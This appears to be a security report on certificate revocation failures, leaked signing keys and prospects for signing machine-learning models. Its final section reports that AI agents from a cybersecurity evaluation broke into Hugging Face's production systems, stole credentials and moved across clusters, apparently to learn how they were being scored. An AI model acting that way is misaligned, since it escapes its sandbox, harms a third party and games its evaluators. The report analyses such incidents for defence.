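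Wrong revocation dates were less common than delays. The researchers compared revocation dates with malware timestamps for 891 certificates whose revocation took effect on a date after issue. For 45 certificates (5.1%), that date was later than the timestamp of the first malware, so 250 malicious files stayed valid. The largest error was 1,019 days. (The paper's summary gives 62 certificates and 402 files, with no explanation for the difference.) In a larger set of 5,410 revoked certificates, 132 had revocation dates after they had expired, and a date that late has no effect on any properly timestamped file.

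### Revocations that don't reach the user

Windows can learn of a revocation by downloading the authority's list or by asking the authority's server about one certificate, known as an online check. Kim and colleagues found failures in both:

| Failure | How many |
|---|---|
| The certificate gives no address for a list or an online check | 788 certificates |
| The list was never available during the study | 13 lists |
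| The server for online checks was unreachable | 15 servers |
| The authority listed a certificate as revoked, then removed it | 278 certificates |
| The list showed a certificate as revoked, but the online check showed it as valid | 19 certificates |

Some of these were due to neglect. One list's address used the domain of a reseller that had closed, and the domain was for sale. One authority said its system had been removing certificates from its list when they expired, and it corrected this after the researchers contacted it.

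Windows 7 and 10 made such failures more serious by accepting a program's signature when they couldn't check for revocation. Industry rules said that software should treat the program as unsigned in that case. Both versions also relied on the online check if it gave an answer, so they accepted malware signed with the 19 certificates in the table's last row.

The researchers recommended that Windows consult both sources and reject a signature if it can't check for revocation. That would be safer, but a laptop without an internet connection might then treat much of its software as unsigned. Even when revocation succeeded, Windows only showed the program as coming from an unknown publisher, and the user could still run it.

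Withdrawing trust too readily also causes damage. Airlock Digital's *When Certificate Trust Fails* describes a faulty update to Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. The update flagged two of DigiCert's genuine root certificates as malware and removed them from Windows' list of trusted certificates, which disrupted systems until Microsoft fixed the update. A mistake about a root certificate can affect every publisher whose certificate depends on it.

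### Certificates that nobody can revoke any more

By 2026, authorities had revoked only 2,072 (17.56%) of the 11,797 certificates from public authorities that had signed malware in Zhao's collection. One unrevoked certificate, issued in July 2013, had signed 2,089 malicious files. About 40% of the malware signed with certificates from public authorities still passed Microsoft's verification tool, which checks for revocation.

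A 2017 study found a higher share, 27 of 111 certificates, but its sample was much smaller and chosen differently, so authorities haven't necessarily become worse. In the newer data, most revocations are of certificates issued since about 2019, which suggests that authorities now pay more attention to abuse.

Authorities still set some revocation dates too late. Zhao and colleagues could check the dates for 1,354 revoked certificates, and 322 (23.78%) were later than the first known malware, which left 2,792 malicious files valid. Authorities had revoked 941 of the 1,354 from the day of issue or earlier, which can't be too late, so all 322 errors were among the other 413. When authorities chose a date partway through a certificate's life, it was too late 78% of the time. The researchers had a large collection and hindsight, so some of these dates may have looked right when the authority set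 them.

For many of the rest, it is too late to set any date. An authority has to sign its revocation lists and answers to online checks, or anyone could forge them. By default, Windows accepts them only if they are signed with the key of the intermediate certificate that issued the publisher's certificate. Some authorities follow a standard that requires them to destroy that key when the intermediate certificate expires. Those authorities can then no longer sign a revocation that Windows will accept, but the malware's signature stays valid because it was timestamped.

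Zhao and colleagues call these "ghost certificates". Of the 9,725 unrevoked certificates in their data, 3,789 (38.96%) met the conditions. In most cases the issuer's certificate had expired, but 411 came from authorities that had closed. They inferred this from the authorities' published records and didn't test every case, though one major authority confirmed that, for this reason, it could not revoke a certificate they had reported.

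One ghost certificate, issued in 2016, had signed more than 60 harmless files before attackers used it to sign malware, including a sample linked to the hacking group APT27. Windows blocks that sample, but other malware signed with the same certificate still passes the Windows signature check. The number of ghost certificates will grow as more intermediate certificates expire. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Windows accept revocations signed with a separate certificate, which an authority could renew for as long as necessary.

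### Old drivers with false dates

Microsoft can also withdraw trust itself, without waiting for a certificate authority, but it may hesitate because doing so could stop people's existing hardware from working. When it took over the signing of new kernel drivers, it avoided this risk by continuing to accept drivers signed with certificates issued before 29 July 2015.

The exception was meant for old drivers, but it depended on the age of the certificate. Attackers could make a new driver qualify by signing it with an old key, often stolen or leaked, and backdating the signature. Cisco Talos' *old certificate new signature* reported that attackers had deployed thousands of malicious drivers this way. More than a dozen of the certificates were available online with their private keys, including some from a 2015 leak at the surveillance company Hacking Team. Many had expired, but nobody had revoked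 them. A timestamp is useful only if the software checking the signature requires it to come from a trustworthy third party.

Microsoft blocked all the certificates that Cisco Talos had identified, but the exception still applied to any others. Microsoft ended the general exception only in April 2026, nearly eleven years after the cut-off date. According to Waxman, Microsoft used two years of data on which drivers people's machines load to decide which old drivers to keep allowing.

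### Android keys with no authority behind them

Android developers issue their own certificates, so no certificate authority can revoke one when its key leaks. The owner has to replace the key on every device that trusts it.

The most powerful of these keys belong to phone manufacturers. A manufacturer's platform key signs the core of the Android system, and any other app signed with it can get the same privileges without asking the user. In November 2022, Google reported malware signed with ten different platform certificates. Rapid7's *Leaked Android Platform Certificates Create Risks for Users* (2022) notes that the malware was adware, a fairly unsophisticated use of such valuable keys, and suggests that the keys may have been widely available. Manufacturers sign system updates with different keys, so the thieves could not send out a malicious update to the whole phone.

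Google advised the manufacturers to replace their platform keys. *The Android Platform Security Model (2023)* (2019) calls this "trivial" because the manufacturer only has to install a new system image, which is true for a single phone. But the manufacturer has to get that image to every phone it has sold, and phones that no longer receive updates will keep trusting the stolen key.

Developers of ordinary apps leak keys too. From April 2023 to August 2024, Meng, Zhang and colleagues searched public GitHub repositories every month for the files in which developers store signing keys (*A Longitudinal Study of Android Apps Signing Key Protection*, 2026). They found 56,510 such files, and 82.5% of them had the password in the same repository. Removing duplicates left 5,673 files that anyone could open.

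They then compared the exposed keys with the signatures on 4,196 real apps and found matches for 278. Of these, 252 came preinstalled on phones, and most of the keys involved were test keys that Google publishes and tells manufacturers not to use. The other 26 were in public app stores and included Baidu's maps and the travel app Ctrip. The study's estimate of more than 10 billion affected users exceeds the world's population and probably reflects download counts. The researchers did confirm the threat by using a leaked key to sign an altered version of Baidu's keyboard app that recorded what the user typed. Their test phone accepted it as an update.

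Meng and colleagues warned the companies responsible, but by the time their paper came out, only one of the store apps' developers had finished replacing its key. Google recommends that app signing keys stay valid for at least 25 years, so waiting for them to expire isn't practical. Developers can change keys, but a phone will accept a thief's version signed with the old key until it receives an update signed with the new one. Google can keep forgeries out of its own store, but many users of the affected apps are in China and get them elsewhere.

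### Shorter certificate lifetimes

If revocation is slow and unreliable, one alternative is to let certificates expire sooner. The CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate authorities and software makers, adopted this approach on 17 November 2025. Its *Ballot CSC-31* cut the maximum lifetime of a publicly trusted code-signing certificate from 39 months to 460 days, for certificates issued from 1 March 2026. Microsoft proposed the change, and no certificate authority voted against it.

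A thief who steals a signing key now has less time to use it. But a certificate lifetime of 460 days is still far longer than the average revocation delay that Kim's team measured in 2017, and if the thief signs and timestamps malware before the certificate expires, the signature stays valid afterward.

The limit will do even less against impostors. In Zhao's data, 84.22% of the certificates attackers obtained under false identities already lasted about a year, compared with 29.25% of those on harmless software. Attackers choose short certificates because they cost less and an authority may revoke them anyway. The new limit therefore mainly affects honest publishers, who have to renew more often, and attackers who steal their keys.

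### Rejecting one signature

Sigstore's certificates last only ten minutes, and normally no key remains afterwards to steal or revoke. But an attacker who takes over an account or build workflow can sign a package during those ten minutes, and the transparency log then proves that the certificate was valid at the time. The malicious TanStack packages were signed this way. Their certificates expired long ago, but expiry doesn't invalidate the signatures, just as it doesn't invalidate timestamped signatures on Windows malware.

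Short-lived certificates do solve the problem of choosing a revocation date. Suppose the publisher in the example had used Sigstore, and the thief had taken over its account instead of copying a key. Each of the four files would have its own certificate and log entry. Users' software could reject the entries for malware A and B and still accept versions 1.0 and 1.1. If it rejected the publisher's identity instead, it would also reject versions 1.0 and 1.1, as Windows does when a certificate is revoked from its day of issue.

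The log also makes the bad signatures easier to find. Kim and colleagues proposed in 2018 that Windows publishers record every file they sign in a public log, so that an authority could see when the abuse began. Sigstore's log already lists every signature made in a project's name. The project has to check the list for entries it didn't make, and those may look just like the others if the attacker used the project's normal workflow.

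Somebody then has to tell users' software which signatures to reject. The log can't do this, because its entries are permanent. Apple can revoke the notarization ticket for a single version of an app. A repository with a signed index can drop the file from the index, and the index's expiry date limits how long a mirror can hide the change. Both methods work only if the user's machine gets fresh information. A machine on an isolated network that checks just the signature and the log's proof will keep accepting the malicious file.

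## Are models enough like packages?

The history of signing so far covers programs, packages and container images. Models reach users by a similar route, but people copy and convert them far more often, and outsiders can rarely rebuild one to check it. However, a few publishers and loading programs account for a large share of downloads, so signing could reach many users if those few adopted it.

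### Large files, and many of them

Checking a signed model requires reading all of it. According to its documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1*, the standard tool for the OpenSSF format, first verifies the signature on the list of files and then recomputes every file's hash.

A machine that hashes 1 GB a second would take 2 minutes 20 seconds to check a 140 GB model with 70 billion parameters. The largest open model that Chinese laboratories released in the first seven months of 2026 had 2.78 trillion parameters, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. At two bytes per parameter, checking it would take the same machine more than an hour and a half.

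Most downloads are much smaller. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. The average model downloaded in 2025 had 20.8 billion parameters, but the median had only 406 million, a size the same machine could hash in about a second. theCUBE Research reports that models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads among repositories that state a size. Old software that keeps fetching small models inflates this share, but hashing is no obstacle for the typical download.

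Even for a large model, the download usually takes longer than the check. A 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes almost 19 minutes to deliver 140 GB, and a program can hash the data as it arrives. The time the check takes matters more when a company keeps the model on a local disk and starts new servers from it many times a day. The company could check the model once and then prevent changes to the stored copy. It could also check the model piece by piece, as Android does with large apps.

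A model release can also contain dozens of files, and signing each one separately would let an attacker combine files from different versions. The OpenSSF format avoids this with one signature over the list of files, much as Debian signs an index. The checking program has to reject files that aren't on the list. Otherwise an attacker could leave the signed weights unchanged and add a Python file for the loading library to run.

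### Copies with new contents

A mirror of a package registry normally delivers the publisher's exact files, so the publisher's signature still works. People who re-upload models often change them first. They may fine-tune a model (train it further), convert it to another file format, or quantize it (store its weights at lower precision to save memory). Any of these steps changes the files' hashes, so the original signature no longer matches.

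*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the relationships that uploaders declared among 1.86 million Hugging Face models. It counts 191,072 links from a fine-tuned model to its parent, so uploaders declared about 10% of the models to be fine-tuned from another. Its licence comparison covers 320,065 parent-child pairs, apparently including other kinds of copy. The number of pairs is 17% of the number of models, but the share of models with a declared parent may differ because a merged model has several parents.

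These figures understate how many models derive from others, because many uploaders don't declare a parent. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, but more than 200,000 models carried a Qwen tag. By December, the declared derivatives alone had passed 170,000, out of more than 3 million public models on the hub, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

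Many users download a converted copy of a model instead of the original. Among the popular models that Longpre and colleagues examined closely, quantized models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Even if every laboratory signed its models, those signatures wouldn't match the files these groups distribute.

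People also build new models from copies rather than from the original. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 18 direct derivatives in Laufer's data, 13 of them quantized and five fine-tuned. The whole family had 147 members over five generations. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report that ranks Unsloth, an account that publishes quantized and ready-to-tune versions, as the third-largest source of derivatives on the hub. Someone who builds on an Unsloth copy may never download the laboratory's signed files.

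Linux distributions are the closest precedent for publishers of quantized models, since they also turn an author's work into new files and vouch for the result themselves. But Debian approves its maintainers and has rules for what they upload, whereas anyone can open an account and publish a quantized model.

### A signed model is quantized

Suppose a laboratory releases a model with 8 billion parameters. The weights take up 16 GB, and the laboratory signs a list of every file's hash. A volunteer downloads the model, checks the signature, and quantizes the weights to four bits. Each weight is now stored as one of 16 codes, with scaling factors alongside, and the file shrinks to a little over 4 GB. The volunteer uploads it under a new name.

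Anyone can still use the laboratory's signature to check a copy of the original 16 GB version. It may also cover parts of the new release. If the volunteer left the tokenizer unchanged, its hash still matches the laboratory's list. But the signature provides no evidence about the new weights, which could come from a different model or contain a backdoor.

If the volunteer includes the laboratory's signature file with the upload, a check of the whole release will fail. That is the correct result, but the user can't tell from it whether the volunteer only quantized the model or an attacker changed it. If most popular copies fail this way, users will learn to ignore the error.

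The volunteer can instead sign the new files and refer to the original in the signed statement. The reference should contain the hash of the laboratory's signed list, because a name such as "the 8B model" could later refer to different files.

| Question about the quantized copy | Laboratory's signature only | With the volunteer's signature | With a signed reference as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who released it? | Unknown | The volunteer | The volunteer |
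| Has anyone altered it since? | Unknown | The user can check | The user can check |
| Which original did it supposedly come from? | Unknown | Unknown | One exact version |
| Did the volunteer only quantize it? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but others can test the claim |

The reference would also help if the laboratory withdrew the original because of a hidden fault. Software could look for signed copies that refer to the faulty version and warn their users. At present, a copy under another name can stay in use long after the original is withdrawn.

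A dishonest volunteer can sign a false reference, so someone still needs to check it. Anyone with the original could repeat the conversion with the same program and settings, then compare hashes. Some methods also use sample data, which the volunteer would have to publish, and rounding differences between machines can change the hash. Alternatively, a build service could do the conversion itself and sign a record of the input, program and output. The user would then have to trust the service, but not the volunteer's account.

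### References that get lost

Hugging Face already has a field for the name of a parent model, but the field doesn't include the parent's hash, and the publisher doesn't have to sign it. The signed statement in the OpenSSF format has room for more information. In the format's June 2025 announcement, Maruseac and colleagues listed custom fields as a future feature and planned to work with the Coalition for Secure AI on details such as the model's version and training data.

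Uploaders may not fill in such a field even if it exists. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced copyright notices that open-source licences require people to keep when they reuse a work. Where a dataset had a proper notice, only 27.59% of the models trained on it kept the notice. Only 5.75% of applications kept the notice of a model they used. A reference for security purposes would be optional, so there is little reason to expect uploaders to take more care with it.

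Long chains make the problem worse. If 90% of copies at each step carried a good reference, a model five steps from the original would have an unbroken chain only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ = 0.59). Laufer and colleagues found some families nearly 40 generations deep.

Tools could write the reference automatically. About 30% of the derivative models in Laufer's data had a description containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which suggests that uploaders accept what their software writes. Such phrases were common for fine-tuned models and adapters (small add-ons that modify a model), but not for quantized or merged models. Developers of quantization programs would therefore have to add a feature that some training libraries already have in a simple form.

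### Training that outsiders can't repeat

Rebuilding the TanStack packages from their public source would have exposed the attack, but nobody outside the laboratory has what they would need to rebuild most models. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

Even if outsiders have the training data, repeating a large training run may cost millions of dollars. Small differences in the order of calculations can also produce different weights, so a mismatch with the original weights would not prove that anyone had tampered with the model. A provenance record can list the program and data a laboratory says it used, but outsiders have to rely on whoever signed the record.

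A reviewer can't read a model's weights the way they would read code. Researchers can test how the model behaves, but a backdoor may respond only to an input they don't try. This weakens the case for waiting a few days before installing a new release. Waiting may help if a model repository contains malicious Python, but there is less reason to expect anyone to find altered weights that quickly.

Models are also usually released differently from packages. A package keeps its name through many versions, so installers such as pnpm can compare a new release with earlier ones. A new model often gets a new repository with no history. To detect a change of signer, software would have to compare all the models from one organisation, and the organisation would have to sign consistently.

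### Few publishers and few loaders

Downloads are so concentrated that a small number of signatures could cover many of them. Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most-downloaded models of each week over five years. The lists contained 2,875 different models, about 0.15% of those on the hub, and these accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. (Hugging Face's March 2026 report attributes the same 49.6% to just 200 models, which looks like a misreading of this result.)

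More recent figures are similar. 华尔街见闻 reports that 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads by July 2026. In *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman examined the 3,000 most-downloaded models that month. The top 100 had 53.4% of the group's downloads, and one small model for comparing sentences had 9.1%. Its publisher could protect hundreds of millions of downloads with one signature if the programs that fetch the model checked that signature.

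Downloads are also concentrated among a few publishers. In Longpre's ranking for August 2024 to August 2025, which covers models less than a year old, the top ten accounts had about 53% of downloads. But the leading publishers change quickly. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022, and none of them was in this top ten. lmstudio-community ranked first with 16.4%, followed by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek with 9.6%. A campaign to persuade the famous laboratories to sign would therefore miss lmstudio-community, the most popular source of new models.

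Programs that load models could check those signatures automatically. Transformers, Hugging Face's own library, is the most common one listed in Laufer's data. The three big repackaging groups mostly serve LM Studio, ComfyUI and Apple's MLX. Developers could ship each program with the key or expected identity of the group that prepares its models, and the program could reject altered copies by default, much as Debian does with packages.

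For models from anyone else, the loader would need a record of the signer's expected identity. It could come with a list for the largest publishers, but somebody would have to decide who belongs on it and keep it current.

### Where model signing stands in late 2026

The OpenSSF format works with almost any kind of signing key. A publisher can use a company certificate, a self-signed certificate, a plain key pair, or Sigstore's short-lived certificates. This flexibility makes the format easier to adopt, but users still have to know which key or identity to expect, just as they do with packages.

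Publishers can use the format without a hub's permission or help because the signature is a separate file. NVIDIA and IBM already use it. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says the format also works on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. The case study describes the integration but doesn't show how many Kaggle models are signed or how many users check the signatures.

Almost no commits on Hugging Face had a valid signature in 2023. Publishers there can add an OpenSSF signature file themselves, but we can't tell from the commit figures how many have done so since.

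Checking a signature also remains separate from loading a model, and no major loading library is known to verify signatures by default. The format's developers provide a command-line program and a Python library that hubs and other tools can build on, and in 2025 they said more library integrations were planned.

### How safetensors became a default

Model developers have adopted another safety measure, the safetensors file format, much more readily. Hugging Face developed it in 2022 as an alternative to pickle files, which can run code when loaded. A safetensors file contains numbers and a description of how they are arranged, but no code. According to Laufer and colleagues, safetensors became the default format in 2023.

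Not every model uses the default format, safetensors. Laufer and colleagues report that only 6.6% of models released with weights used it. Longpre and colleagues could get a model's size from safetensors data for 23.6% of the 851,000 models in their main sample. The two studies selected and counted models differently, and neither measures the share of downloads, but both figures are far above any measured rate of signing on the hub.

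One reason is that safetensors has an immediate benefit unrelated to security. Models can load faster because a program can use the weights directly from the file without first copying them in memory. A signature doesn't make anything faster, and it helps only if somebody checks it.

Loading a safetensors file also requires no decision about whether to trust its maker, because the format leaves no place for code to run. Nobody has to guard a key or look up an identity. Anyone can convert an old pickle file to safetensors, even if its publisher has disappeared, and a quantized copy in safetensors gets the same protection as the original. With signing, only the publisher can produce the publisher's signature, and converting the file invalidates it.

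Signing can copy part of safetensors' success. A library could sign models when it saves them and check them when it loads them, so most people would never see the extra steps. But someone would still have to decide whose signatures to accept. Safetensors itself can't detect altered weights, so an attacker can replace a model with a backdoored version stored in a valid safetensors file.

### What the July 2026 intrusion reached

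Hugging Face users who don't check signatures depend on the hub to deliver the right files. In July 2026, intruders got into part of its production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that they began with a malicious dataset, which exploited two flaws in how the hub processed datasets to run code on one of its machines. From there the intruders took control of the underlying server, collected passwords and keys for the company's cloud systems, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

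The intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. The company found no evidence that they had changed public models, datasets or applications, and it verified that its container images and published software packages were clean. At the time of the statement, it was still investigating whether the intruders had reached customers' or partners' data. It replaced the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines, and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

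The incident shows that an intruder can get deep into the systems of the largest hub, although it isn't an example of a hub delivering tampered models. The route the intruders used is hard to close completely because a hub has to process files from strangers. The intruders were AI agents, and METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that they came from an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored, so their leaving public models alone is little evidence of what an attacker who wanted to alter those models could have done.

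Users also had to rely mostly on Hugging Face's own word. "No evidence of tampering" is weaker than proof that every file is unchanged, and Hugging Face used the stronger phrase "verified clean" only for its own software. A company that had recorded a model's hashes before July could compare them with the hub's current files. Someone downloading the model for the first time would have needed a publisher's signature. They would also have had to learn the publisher's identity somewhere other than the model's page, because an intruder might be able to edit that page too.

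A signature from the hub would have helped only if the intruders couldn't reach its signing key. They took credentials from running systems, and could have taken a signing key stored there too. Keeping the key offline would be hard for a hub that has to approve thousands of uploads a day quickly. The hub would have to either sign new files with an online key or have publishers sign their own.
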